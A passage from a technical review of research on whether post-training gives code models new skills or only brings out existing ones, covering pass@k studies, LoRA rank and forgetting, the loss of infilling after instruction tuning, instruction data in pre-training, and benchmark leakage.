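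Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics. Yang's one test on code ran DeepScaleR and ProRL on 542 problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and the result depended on the token limit. With a limit of 8,000 tokens, both did better than the base model on the first attempt, and neither had a confirmed crossover. With a limit of 2,000, both did worse than the base model at every number of attempts up to 64, because the limit cut off more of their answers than of the base model's.

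### What one success in many attempts shows

Code suits this kind of test better than mathematics because correct answers are harder to guess. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would hit it within 256 attempts about 23 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues had to read the reasoning behind rare correct answers to rule out lucky guesses. A program has to give the right output on every test input, which a guess will almost never do.

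The advantage disappears if the tests are weak. Suppose a problem has a yes-or-no answer and only four tests. A program that follows an unrelated rule and is right half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of passing all four, so 100 varied wrong programs will almost certainly include one that passes. With 40 tests, the chance per program is about one in a trillion. Weak tests would also favour the base model in a comparison, because its attempts are usually more varied, which makes it more likely that one will pass by luck.

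Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* that even a good test suite checks only some of the possible inputs. They instead used a verifier, which tries to prove that a program meets a formal specification for every input. If pass@k were measured this way, luck would have little effect on it, provided that the specification is right and the model cannot change it.

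### Problems the starting model never solved

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can go further comes from code. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a benchmark called DELTA, which generates families of similar programming problems from templates. One group of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots that carry strips of coloured tape. The researchers invented a small text language for its machines, so no model could have seen programs in it, and explained the rules in the prompt. This program accepts a robot if its tape, made up of red and blue pieces, has a blue piece directly followed by a red one:

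```text
START start:
    NEXT s0
PULLER_RB s0:
    [R] s0
    [B] s1
PULLER_RB s1:
    [B] s1
    [R] end
END end
```

Each "puller" removes the front piece of tape and routes the robot by that piece's colour. A robot with no tape left has no route to follow, so the machine rejects it.

Problems in the HAS family require a machine that finds a longer pattern, such as blue, red, red, red. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each, which puts its average success rate below about 0.02 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning with an all-or-nothing reward made no progress because every attempt in every group failed.

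Sun and colleagues then trained in two phases. For about 100 steps they rewarded the share of tests that a program passed. This partial credit soon stopped helping, and still less than 1 per cent of the model's programs passed every test. But the model now succeeded occasionally, so they switched to the all-or-nothing reward. Almost nothing seemed to change for another 450 steps, but then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole test set.

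The scale of training helps explain the long wait. Each step used 16 programs for each of 48 problems, or 768 in total. At a success rate of 0.1 per cent, that gives less than one correct program per step, but about 350 over 450 steps. An evaluation with 128 attempts can easily miss a behaviour that will appear during training and be reinforced.

A rise from no successes in thousands of attempts to near-perfect results fits the definition of acquiring a skill, even if parts of the skill were familiar. A supporter of the elicitation view could object that the model already had the main idea. In a failed answer that Sun and colleagues print, the untrained model proposed a machine that tracks how much of the pattern it has seen, which is the correct approach. It then rejected any tape that began with red, when it should have moved on to the next piece. It lacked the ability to carry the idea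 out in an unfamiliar language.

The recipe failed on the PREPEND family, in which a machine has to put new colours at the front of the tape although it can only add them at the end. Partial credit rose a little, but the model never produced a complete solution. Practice on easier families can replace partial credit, but the choice of family matters. Training on machines that match more general patterns led to near mastery of HAS, while training on machines that compare binary numbers, which are about as hard, did not. Reusing earlier successes and showing the model a failed test each made the breakthrough come sooner, but reuse slowed the final improvement and the test feedback made training less stable.

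To see how far such skills carry over, Sun and colleagues used another family of problems, in which the model writes a Python program to predict where bouncing objects will be at a given time. They trained the same model on 6,000 basic problems of six kinds, such as a rotating container or added gravity:

| Test problems | Solved after training |
|---|---|
| Basic, same kinds as in training | 70–85% |
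| Easy | 50–75% |
| Medium | 15–50% |
| Hard | Under 10% |
| Two kinds combined | 60–70% |
| Special cases with perfectly repeating paths | Near 0% |

Before training, the model scored near zero on the combined problems, so it had learned pieces of code that it could combine in new ways. But the repeating paths require a different insight, which the model did not learn from training on the ordinary cases.

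Partial credit also helps on more practical tasks. Ma and colleagues trained models to write programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, together with the proofs that the verifier needs. Before training, 66.1 per cent of the programs passed on held-out problems. An all-or-nothing reward raised this to 71.0 per cent, and a reward for the share of proof requirements met raised it to 93.5 per cent. These are ordinary success rates, so they don't show whether the untrained model would have caught up if given many more attempts. But they suggest that a small gain with one reward is poor evidence of what reinforcement learning can achieve with another.

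### A few solutions from a teacher

When a model never solves a problem, a stronger model can supply solutions for it to learn from. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) first gave a model 256 attempts at each mathematics problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed to solve them. They chose ten problems that it solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it failed to solve in 256. A stronger model wrote solutions to these 20 problems. They trained the first model on those solutions, then used reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They ran this cycle three times.

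Reinforcement learning combined with a teacher's solutions raised average pass@256 on three sets of mathematics problems by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, which were five Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Because the method used the teacher's solutions, the improvement cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. The models were not tested on code.

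The result is also a reason to doubt that pass@256 marks the boundary between old and new ability. About 60 worked solutions cannot contain much mathematics. They may have taught the models a few broadly useful habits, or made them more likely to use knowledge they already had but almost never used. Either effect could explain a higher score at 256 attempts.

### Gains and losses in the same model

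The most informative comparison for code is from October 2026. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, started from a true base model, Qwen3-14B-Base. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They then took 1,024 samples for each of 377 problems from CodeContests, a collection of competition problems:

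| Version of Qwen3-14B | pass@1 | pass@64 | pass@256 | pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 19.7 | 51.3 | 57.9 | 63.1 |
| Trained on mathematics | 25.8 | 53.2 | 58.8 | 63.7 |
| Trained on mathematics and code | 31.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 | 60.5 |

The copy trained on code gained most at the first attempt and fell behind the base model somewhere between 64 and 256 attempts. It solved 12 problems that the base model never solved and failed on 22 that the base model had solved. If each change were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight, so the net loss is uncertain. Individual changes can still be large. On a problem about switching on lamps, the base model failed 1,024 times and the trained copy succeeded 74 times.

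One of the lost problems asks for the sum of the differences between all pairs in a list of up to 100,000 numbers. The base model solved it in 375 of 1,024 attempts, at least once by sorting the list first, which makes the calculation fast. The copy trained on code never solved it because every program it wrote ran out of time. Its reward was the share of ten tests passed, so training may have reinforced slow, simple programs that passed only the tests with short inputs. The same kind of reward helped DELTA's model start learning.

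Training on mathematics alone produced about half of the first-attempt gain on CodeContests, 6.1 points out of 11.9. Mathematics problems cannot have taught the model much about writing programs, so this part of the gain looks like elicitation, much like StarCoder's improvement after tuning on HTML. But the benefit depends on the starting model. After the same training, the first-attempt score of Gemma-3-12B, an instruct model from Google, fell slightly on the same coding problems, from 23.3 to 21.2 per cent.

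Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods that the base model and the mathematics-trained copy used on 240 questions, some of them programming problems. Each model answered each question 16 times. The base model used an average of 3.24 different methods per question and the trained copy used 2.66, as expected from sharpening. But 12.7 per cent of the trained copy's answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16. On one LiveCodeBench problem, all the base model's programs compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained copy's used binary search, which is much faster.

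Sixteen samples are too few to show that such a method is new, because a method with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 answers 44 per cent of the time. This copy also saw no code in this stage of training, so it must have learned binary search earlier.

More training brought diminishing returns on code. According to a trend fitted to the first 200 steps, the copy trained on both mathematics and code gained about 1.3 points on LiveCodeBench for each doubling of computing time, compared with 6.6 points on the 2024 AIME mathematics problems. When the researchers continued training to 350 steps, the trend predicted mathematics scores fairly well but coding scores less reliably.

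Large gains after many attempts did appear on BoxNet, a planning task in which a model directs boxes to their targets. Within 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 34 of 100 problems, the mathematics-trained copy 51 and the copy trained on both subjects 67. Cheng and colleagues argue that even these gains need not involve new methods. In their mathematical model, reinforcement learning only changes how often a language model picks each method from a fixed stock. Pass@1024 rises if training favours a method that was rare but right, and falls if it favours a different one. The rise occurs because problems that used to need 10,000 attempts may now need only 500. A gain at 1,024 attempts can therefore show that a problem has come within practical reach, but to show that the method is new, researchers need a task like Manufactoria, where they know what the model could have learned beforehand.

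## What tuning changes in the weights and what it makes worse

If tuning only brings out what a model already knows, it should need only a small, simple change to the weights, and it should leave the model's other knowledge in place. Researchers have checked the first prediction by limiting or analysing the weight changes, and the second by looking inside tuned models and testing them on tasks the tuning did not cover.

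### The same model trained in two ways

Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, trained the base model Llama-2-7B on code by two routes. For continued pre-training they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python files from public repositories. For instruction tuning they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers, produced with GPT-4, and made up to 16 passes through them. They ran both kinds of training with full fine-tuning, which adjusts every weight, and with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. To measure forgetting, they averaged the model's scores on three multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science:

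| Training | Method | HumanEval | Common sense and science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training, 20 billion tokens | LoRA, rank 16 | 16.2 | 63.5 |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 19.6 | 62.6 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 22.4 | 61.7 |
| | Full | 26.3 | 54.5 |
| Instruction tuning, 4 passes | LoRA, rank 16 | 35.8 | 65.2 |
| | LoRA, rank 64 | 41.7 | 63.2 |
| | LoRA, rank 256 | 49.8 | 63.1 |
| | Full | 47.0 | 51.2 |

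Instruction tuning raised HumanEval scores far more than continued pre-training did, with about 1.5 per cent as many tokens. Biderman and colleagues expected this, because questions with answers resemble HumanEval much more than ordinary files do. Such a large gain from so little data suggests that tuning brought out what Llama-2 already knew, but GPT-4's answers may also have contained programming knowledge that Llama-2 lacked. When the researchers allowed up to 256 attempts per problem, the tuned models were well ahead of the base model at first, but the gaps began to shrink after about 16 attempts.

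In continued pre-training, LoRA trailed full fine-tuning at every rank, and the gap grew with the amount of data. At rank 256, LoRA needed all 20 billion tokens to reach roughly the score that full fine-tuning reached with 4 billion. In instruction tuning, LoRA matched the best score of full fine-tuning at rank 256 (49.7 per cent, after eight passes), but not at the more usual ranks of 16 and 64.

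Tuning on other instruction data needed a lower rank than tuning on code. Rank 64 came close to full fine-tuning on mathematics, and rank 16 matched it on conversation after tuning on a general mixture. Learning to converse therefore seems to take a simpler change in the weights than learning to answer programming questions, which makes the superficial alignment hypothesis more plausible for chat than for code.

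### What rank measures

The rank of a matrix is the number of independent patterns it contains. Suppose training changes a small block of weights by these amounts:

```text
2  4  6
1  2  3
3  6  9
```

Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 3), so the rank is 1. The column (2, 1, 3) and the row (1, 2, 3) are enough to rebuild the whole block, so storing it takes six numbers instead of nine.

If the 9 becomes a 10, the last row no longer fits the pattern and the rank rises to 2. But the old rank-1 matrix is still a close approximation, accounting for over 99 per cent of the new one when measured by the sum of squared entries. The useful figure is therefore the lowest rank that gives a close approximation.

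Biderman and colleagues subtracted the original weights from the fully fine-tuned ones and calculated the rank needed to account for 90 per cent of the difference. After continued pre-training on code, one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needed a rank above 1,500. The ranks were already 10 to 100 times typical LoRA ranks after the first 250 million tokens, and they rose with more training.

This result is only weak evidence about instruction tuning, although it appears to contradict the prediction of a simple change. The analysis covered only continued pre-training, where even supporters of the elicitation view expect a model to learn new things. Biderman and colleagues acknowledge that changes from instruction tuning may have a lower rank. Training can also produce a complicated change when a simpler one would have worked. And a high-rank change need not contain much knowledge, since adding small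 random numbers to a matrix produces a high-rank change that contains none.

A low-rank update can still be a long program in the task-complexity sense. A rank-256 adapter for an 8-billion-weight Llama model takes up about 1.4 gigabytes, several times as much as 73 million tokens of text.

The AI company Thinking Machines, in *LoRA Without Regret*, later varied the rank from 1 to 512 on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. With well-chosen settings, high-rank LoRA learned about as efficiently as full fine-tuning from instruction and reasoning data of typical size. Low-rank adapters kept pace at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks, apparently because they had run out of capacity. Tuning data evidently contain more to learn than a simple change of format. But the researchers measured how well the models predicted the tuning text, so much of what the adapters learned may have been wording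 unrelated to skill.

In reinforcement learning on mathematics, even a rank-1 adapter matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines attributes this to how little information the rewards carry. If each attempt yields about one bit, 32 attempts at each of 10,000 problems yield 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for the 8-billion-weight model has 3 million weights. Supervised tuning can draw information from every token of a solution. This helps explain why training on a teacher's solutions extended what models could solve in several of the experiments described earlier, while training on rewards alone often did not.

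### Facts and programs inside the model

Comparing weights shows how much tuning changed, but not whether the model's old knowledge still works. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, looked for facts inside base and tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. A model processes text in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, called an internal state, for every token. The researchers asked the models whether statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France" were true. They then ran the false statement again with one internal state copied from the true one. If the answer moved towards "true", the copied state carried some of the relevant knowledge.

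Repeating this for every token and layer gave a map of where each model handled the facts. On seven sets of statements, the maps of the base and tuned Llama models correlated at about 0.98 or higher, where 1 is a perfect match. Setting all weak effects to zero in both maps somewhat exaggerates the similarity.

Du and colleagues also copied states between the base model and the tuned model. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. Post-training therefore kept the old representations usable and added new ones. A model's knowledge of Python functions may survive in the same way, but the experiment tested only statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers.

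*LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (Christensen, Ray and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a model internally represents a program before writing it. Each prompt described a task, such as adding up the digits of a number in Java, and ended with the same formatting instruction. After the model had processed the whole prompt, the researchers blocked its access to the task description. The model could then write the right program only if its internal states at the formatting instruction already contained the task.

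Researchers tested 26 instruct models on 31 tasks in each of ten programming languages. The models that were best at programming still wrote many correct programs. Several of these models stored the function and the language as separable parts of the task. The researchers calculated one change to the internal states that represented a function and another that represented a language, then applied both while the model processed a prompt that named neither. The model usually wrote that function in that language, even though the change for the function was calculated only from prompts about other languages.

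Base models did substantially worse than their instruct versions when they lost access to the description. Christensen and colleagues think post-training encourages a model to form a lasting representation of the request. They caution that instruct models have probably also seen more code during post-training and that they had to prompt the base models differently, so they cannot isolate the effect of instruction tuning. A base model may also keep this information at other positions in the prompt. Still, the result is what we would expect if the intermediate view is right, since holding on to a specification while writing code is part of applying knowledge.

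Another experiment in the study shows that tuning sometimes needs to add only a little. Christensen and colleagues tuned instruct models on nine Python examples of a single invented function, such as `vantril`, which counts the different digits in a number. The stronger models could then write the function in several other languages. A control model with little training on code learned the Python version but could not write it in the other languages. The stronger models learned the function's name and definition from the nine examples, but they had learned how to express the same computation in Java or Haskell from earlier training.

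### The cost to completion and infilling

As noted earlier, most instruct models in *Lost in the Flow with Code Talkers* were worse than their base versions at infilling, or filling a gap in existing code. The largest losses came on SAFIM, a set of 17,720 gaps in Python, C++, Java and C# programs. This table compares them with results on BigCodeBench, where the model completes a Python function from its opening line and description:

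| Model | Infilling, base | Infilling, instruct | Completion, base | Completion, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 48.0 | 46.4 | 39.7 | 46.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 69.7 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 59.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 60.3 | 23.6 | 38.5 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 64.3 | 11.0 | 47.0 | 49.4 |

After instruction tuning, the 33-billion-weight DeepSeek-Coder lost more than 50 points on infilling but gained two on completion. Tuning more likely taught it to write whole answers, which do not fit into a gap, than made it forget how to program, because forgetting would have lowered both scores.

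The researchers classified 50 failed answers from each model on each test, and the results support this for DeepSeek-Coder. On SAFIM, unnecessary code, such as an extra function or a continuation past the end of the gap, accounted for 10 per cent of failures in the 6.7-billion-weight base model and 58 per cent in its instruct version. For the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the share was 22 per cent in both versions, which is consistent with its much smaller loss.

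The 61 per cent drop mentioned earlier, for the smallest DeepSeek-Coder model on an infilling test made from HumanEval, is doubtful. In the study's problem-by-problem comparison on the same test, the instruct model solved 103 problems that the base model failed, and failed 48 that the base model solved. These two results cannot both describe the same answers. If the problem-by-problem comparison used answers with the stray text removed, the apparent drop was mostly due to formatting.

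The researchers also tuned the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B themselves, on 75,000 examples and then on another 110,000, and tested it at 12 points along the way. After 5 per cent of the first set, about 3,750 examples, it solved 81.7 per cent of HumanEval, the same as at the end. The elicitation view predicts this early plateau. The average infilling score fell only from 66.1 to 64.6.

Tuning raised the model's score at completing methods inside a class from 35.9 to 59.3 per cent, but lowered its completion score on BigCodeBench from 39.7 to 27.9. Alibaba's own instruct version of the same model had improved on BigCodeBench, so the loss must come from the particular data or settings used in this tuning.

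### When thinking step by step hurts

Tuning can also change how a model responds to advice in the prompt. Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, added the comment "Think step by step before implementing" to HumanEval problems and compared base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Size | Base, plain prompt | Base, step by step | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, step by step |
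|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 9.8 | 23.2 | 64.6 | 49.4 |
| 7B | 17.7 | 34.1 | 84.1 | 83.5 |
| 14B | 15.9 | 44.5 | 84.1 | 86.6 |

In the smallest model, the comment raised the base version's score by 13.4 points and lowered the instruct version's by 15.2. At 7 billion weights the instruct version lost only 0.6 points, and at 14 billion it gained 2.4, but neither change is statistically significant. In DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, the comment made no significant difference to either version.

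Ghoshal and colleagues estimate that about a third of the loss came from a limit of 512 tokens per answer. With the comment, the small instruct model's answers grew from an average of 227 tokens to 339, and the share that hit the limit without a complete program rose from 1.2 to 9.1 per cent. None of those answers passed. Among the answers that fit, success still fell from 66.7 to 52.3 per cent, so the comment also led to worse programs.

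The base model's improvement probably has little to do with reasoning. With the comment, its answers shortened from an average of 317 tokens to 253, and fewer of them hit the limit. Its scores with the plain prompt are also suspiciously low. The 7-billion-weight base model solved 17.7 per cent of HumanEval here, but 67.1 per cent of the stricter HumanEval+ in Sivapiran and Uddin's tests. The comment may have helped the base models finish a program and stop.

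The small instruct model had not lost the ability to solve the problems, as Ghoshal and colleagues found when they tried other prompts. They tested 12 opening comments and reported results for half of HumanEval. The model solved 34.1 per cent of these problems with the step-by-step comment and 47.6 per cent with the plain prompt, but 78.0 per cent with at least one of the 12. Many of its failures therefore depended on the wording of the prompt.

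### Hidden or forgotten

Such losses fit the elicitation view. A base model can continue a file, fill a gap or answer a question. Its probabilities for all possible outputs add up to 1, so tuning that makes complete, explained answers more probable must make other outputs less probable, such as a short fragment that stops where the existing code resumes. The knowledge needed to write that fragment can remain in the weights.

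But new learning can overwrite old knowledge, so a lower score alone does not distinguish the two explanations. A better test is how easily the ability comes back. Researchers could remove stray text from the answers, put solved examples in the prompt and allow many attempts. They could also subtract part of the weight change (the reverse of weight-difference transfer) or briefly retrain the model on the lost task. If a few hundred infilling examples restored a skill that took billions of tokens to learn, that would show tuning had only hidden it.

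Real forgetting would persist despite these remedies. Suppose a base model reliably gives the correct argument order for a rarely used library function. The tuned model has lost that fact if it gets the order wrong in every form of question and over many attempts, and needs about as many examples to relearn it as a model that never learned it.

The most likely case of real forgetting is in Biderman and colleagues' experiment. After 16 passes of full instruction tuning on code, the average score on common-sense and science tests fell to 41.4 per cent, while guessing would give about 33. These tests compare the probabilities of fixed answers, so extra text in the model's output cannot explain the drop.

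The model could learn to program equally well with less damage to its other abilities. Full fine-tuning scored 49.7 per cent on HumanEval after eight passes over the data and 44.6 on the other tests, while rank-256 LoRA scored 49.8 on HumanEval after four passes and 63.1 on the other tests. The learning rate may explain some of the difference. Full instruction tuning on code worked best at five times the rate used for continued pre-training, and a higher rate disrupts more of what the model already knows.

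Some of this kind of forgetting can be reversed. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth et al., 2024) analysed the models that Biderman and colleagues had trained. Full fine-tuning had made only small changes to the strongest directions in each weight matrix, while LoRA had added strong new directions unlike any in the original. In a model tuned on mathematics with LoRA at rank 256, the researchers reduced the strongest new direction in each matrix to 30 per cent of its strength. This undid a third of the forgetting, measured by how well the model predicted ordinary text, and lowered the model's accuracy on mathematics by only 0.1 per cent.

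When researchers turn down one direction in each weight matrix, a third of the lost knowledge returns, so tuning cannot have erased that part. The other two thirds could have been forgotten, or the rest of the weight change could be interfering with it. Researchers can't use the same repair after full fine-tuning, which caused more forgetting and added almost no such directions. Briefly retraining those models on general text would be a better test, because knowledge that tuning had only hidden should return much faster than a model could learn it from scratch.

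## Where pre-training ends and tuning begins

Most of the experiments described so far assume that a released base model is the product of ordinary pre-training. If tuning then brings out an ability quickly, researchers infer that the base model learned it from text and code. This assumption has become harder to defend. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, point out that from late 2023 developers began to describe adding instruction data to pre-training. Their examples include the first Qwen models and an early version of Olmo. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of its pre-training text to look more like questions with answers.

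### Instruction data in the base model

Olmo 3 is the best-documented case. Ettinger and colleagues list everything in its 100-billion-token mid-training mix, which the model goes through before its release as a base model:

| Kind of data | Billions of tokens |
|---|---|
| Web pages and PDFs | 32.4 |
| Code files, and Python rewritten by a language model | 20.0 |
| Synthetic mathematics | 19.2 |
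| Synthetic questions with answers | 13.9 |
| Written-out reasoning, mostly by other models | 8.3 |
| Instructions with responses | 6.1 |

The last three rows, 28 billion tokens in all, look much like post-training data. The instructions alone make up about 16 million documents, seven times the number of examples in Olmo 3's later instruction tuning. Most are short items from a collection called Flan, and the rest come from data built to instruction-tune an earlier model, Tülu 3. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the pool of mid-training data for the earlier OLMo 2 already held 17 billion tokens from Flan.

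Some of the reasoning came from stronger models, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which wrote out how to debug a program or work back from an answer to the original problem. In a small trial, a model trained only on web pages at this stage solved 7.9 per cent of HumanEval problems, while one whose mix included the new reasoning data solved 19.5 per cent. If such a base model later programs well after light tuning, it may be drawing on what it learned from a stronger model.

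In a full-length trial, however, the effect on code was small. Ettinger and colleagues trained on one mix with the instructions and reasoning and on another without them, keeping the total number of tokens the same. The average code score was 24.4 with them and 23.3 without, while mathematics improved from 43.1 to 48.7. The choice between code and other subjects mattered far more:

| Mid-training mix | Code | Infilling |
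|---|---|---|
| More web pages, questions and instructions; no mathematics, code or reasoning | 11.9 | 0.1 |
| Final mix | 31.2 | 31.7 |
| More mathematics, code and reasoning; no questions or instructions | 35.6 | 37.7 |

Infilling looks like acquisition. It was close to zero without the right data because Olmo 3 learned it in mid-training, from code files with a hidden middle section that the model had to predict. The threefold difference in the code score is harder to classify. Mid-training is very short compared with pre-training, which had already included far more code. Much of the gain from mid-training could therefore be elicitation too, by the reasoning that supporters of the elicitation view apply to instruction tuning.

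A base model may have trained on instructions even if its output doesn't show it. Ettinger and colleagues removed the special markers that separate a request from its response and joined the messages with blank lines. When they left the markers in, the model printed them in its answers and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 per cent to zero, mainly because the scoring program could no longer find the answer. When they replaced the markers with ordinary text, the score was 46.0 per cent. The developers therefore saved the markers for instruction tuning, although the base model had already trained on much of the content that usually goes with them.

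The claim that "the base model already knew" can still be true under these conditions, but it means only that the model had the ability before the final tuning. The model may not have learned it from ordinary files on GitHub. Vergara-Browne and colleagues largely avoided this problem by measuring pre-trained models that had not yet gone through mid-training. Many of the experiments on self-generated data and reinforcement learning started from Qwen models, whose training data are not public. If the later Qwen models were also pre-trained on many instructions, those experiments show what a second round of instruction data adds to the first.

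### Varying the mixture

To find out what instruction data contribute in pre-training, researchers need to change the mixture and keep everything else the same. Rubin (2026), in *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code*, did this in October 2026 with small models that use about 180 million weights for each token. In every run, 70 per cent of the pre-training tokens came from ordinary Python files. The other 30 per cent came from three sources in varying proportions:

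- OpenCodeInstruct, Ahmad and colleagues' Python exercises for instruction tuning, in a refined version with about 445,000 examples
- 12 "curated" synthetic tasks, such as predicting what a short program prints, applying a series of text replacements, or finding the shortest path through a grid
- 15 simpler tasks that researchers often use to probe language models, such as copying a sequence or closing nested brackets

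Rubin then fine-tuned every model in the same way, for 1,000 steps on OpenCodeInstruct, and gave it 20 attempts at each of HumanEval's 164 problems. These are the results for mixtures of the first two sources:

| Varied part of the pre-training data | pass@20 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Curated tasks only | 15.9 | 26 |
| 25% code instructions, 75% curated tasks | 18.9 | 31 |
| 50% of each | 20.7 | 34 |
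| 75% code instructions, 25% curated tasks | 22.6 | 37 |
| Code instructions only | 19.5 | 32 |
| Neither (ordinary Python throughout) | 16.5 | 27 |

The best mixture for the whole corpus was 70 per cent ordinary Python, 22.5 per cent code instructions and 7.5 per cent synthetic tasks. The synthetic tasks helped in small amounts, but not without the code instructions. Models given more practice learned ten of the 12 tasks measurably faster, yet a model trained only on Python and these tasks solved one problem fewer than a model trained without the tasks.

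All the models had the same fine-tuning on code instructions, but the one also pre-trained on them solved five more problems than the one pre-trained on ordinary Python. Rubin cautions that part of this benefit comes from repeated exposure, because the pre-training and fine-tuning used the same OpenCodeInstruct examples. The result therefore doesn't show that instruction data build abilities in pre-training that later tuning cannot. In a run of 60,000 steps, the best mixture would include about 3.5 billion tokens of code instructions, or roughly 8,000 for each example. A typical exercise with its solution is much shorter than that, so the model would have seen each one many times. A fairer control would take the model pre-trained on ordinary Python and fine-tune it on the exercises for as long as the other model trained on them.

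The differences are also small. A mixture of half code instructions and a quarter each of the two kinds of synthetic task beat the ordinary Python model by six problems, with a 95 per cent interval from a loss of 0.6 points to a gain of 7.9. Rubin also reports each model's best score from ten checkpoints during fine-tuning, which inflates the results by 0.2 to 1.6 points. Because OpenCodeInstruct differs from the synthetic tasks in layout and content, the experiment cannot separate learning the form of an answer from learning to program.

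The study also tested an automatic method for choosing the mixture, which favours the data that the model is expected to get better at predicting soonest. In all three runs where the method could change the balance between sources, it cut code instructions to less than 2 per cent of the varied part. These models scored 2.4 to 11.0 points below models trained on fixed mixtures, despite the same fine-tuning. Better prediction of the training text was not a reliable sign of programming ability, as with the library signatures that models memorised but could not use.

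### Whether early learning lasts

The order of the training stages would matter a great deal if later tuning erased what a model had just learned. Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued the pre-training of several models on educational web pages collected after each model's original data ended, then asked the models questions drawn from daily news. On multiple-choice questions about events after the cut-off, the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 got 11.8 per cent of the questions right that it had previously got wrong, and got 6.0 per cent wrong that it had previously got right. Learning and forgetting occurred together in every model and setting they tried.

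OLMo 2 and Llama-3.1-8B next received identical instruction tuning, with and without the continued pre-training. After tuning, the updated versions still had more knowledge of recent events. Preference tuning then improved the updated OLMo 2 further but made the updated Llama slightly worse. News is very different from code, but the result fits the intermediate view and agrees with the Gleam experiment, in which a model kept what it had learned of the language after weight-difference transfer.

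### Test problems in the training data

Leakage makes it harder to tell which stage a skill came from. Suppose a benchmark contains this problem:

```python
def longest_run(text):
    """Return the length of the longest run of one character.
    >>> longest_run("aabbbc")
    3
    """
```

Someone posts a solution on GitHub, and it ends up in the training data:

```python
def longest_run(text):
    best = run = 0
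    previous = None
    for char in text:
        run = run + 1 if char == previous else 1
        best = max(best, run)
        previous = char
    return best
```

A model can now pass a test by reproducing a memorized solution. If that solution was in the pre-training data, the base model will probably produce it within a few attempts, and tuning will appear to have brought out an existing skill. The base model may never produce a solution that was only in the tuning data, however often it tries, so tuning will appear to have taught a new skill. In both cases, the model may be unable to solve a slightly different problem.

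Benchmark questions often leak even into well-known datasets. When Ettinger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's mid-training sources for them, they found complete validation and test sets, many of them in Flan and in a synthetic collection from NVIDIA. They trained one model with the matches removed and another on the original data. Some scores, such as those on the reading test DROP, were considerably higher with the leaked material. The GSM8K score was lower with it, even though the whole benchmark had leaked, probably because the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test. Both models scored close to zero on a set of LeetCode programming problems. A leak is therefore a reason to suspect that a score is inflated, but it does not prove it.

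Larger models can probably make more use of leaked code. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, tests whether models can repair real bugs from public repositories, where the original repairs are also public. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI stopped reporting results on it after finding evidence that leading models could write the reference repairs from memory. Outsiders can rarely check for this. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* that most models have no public figures on how much of the test data they were trained on, and nobody can measure this overlap without access to the training data.

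### Practice on the type of task

A model can also have an advantage without having seen any of the test problems. Suppose its training data include thousands of exercises like this one:

```python
def count_vowels(text):
    """Return the number of vowels in the text.
    >>> count_vowels("banana")
    3
    """
    return sum(char in "aeiou" for char in text)
```

This teaches the model to follow a function header, a description and an example with a short body that returns a value, without giving away the answer to `longest_run`. A model that has learned as much Python, but mostly from long web application files, will do worse on the test. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call this "training on the test task" and regard it as legitimate but a serious problem for comparisons between models.

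Researchers compared 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion weights. At the same amount of pre-training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher than older ones on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a test of mathematics problems. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and the gap shrank to half a point on both tests.

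A further experiment makes it unlikely that memorised test questions were the cause. On two other benchmarks, old and new models did equally well when they were scored on which answer they assigned the highest probability as a continuation. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models did better. The questions had not changed, so the newer models must have been better at the multiple-choice format.

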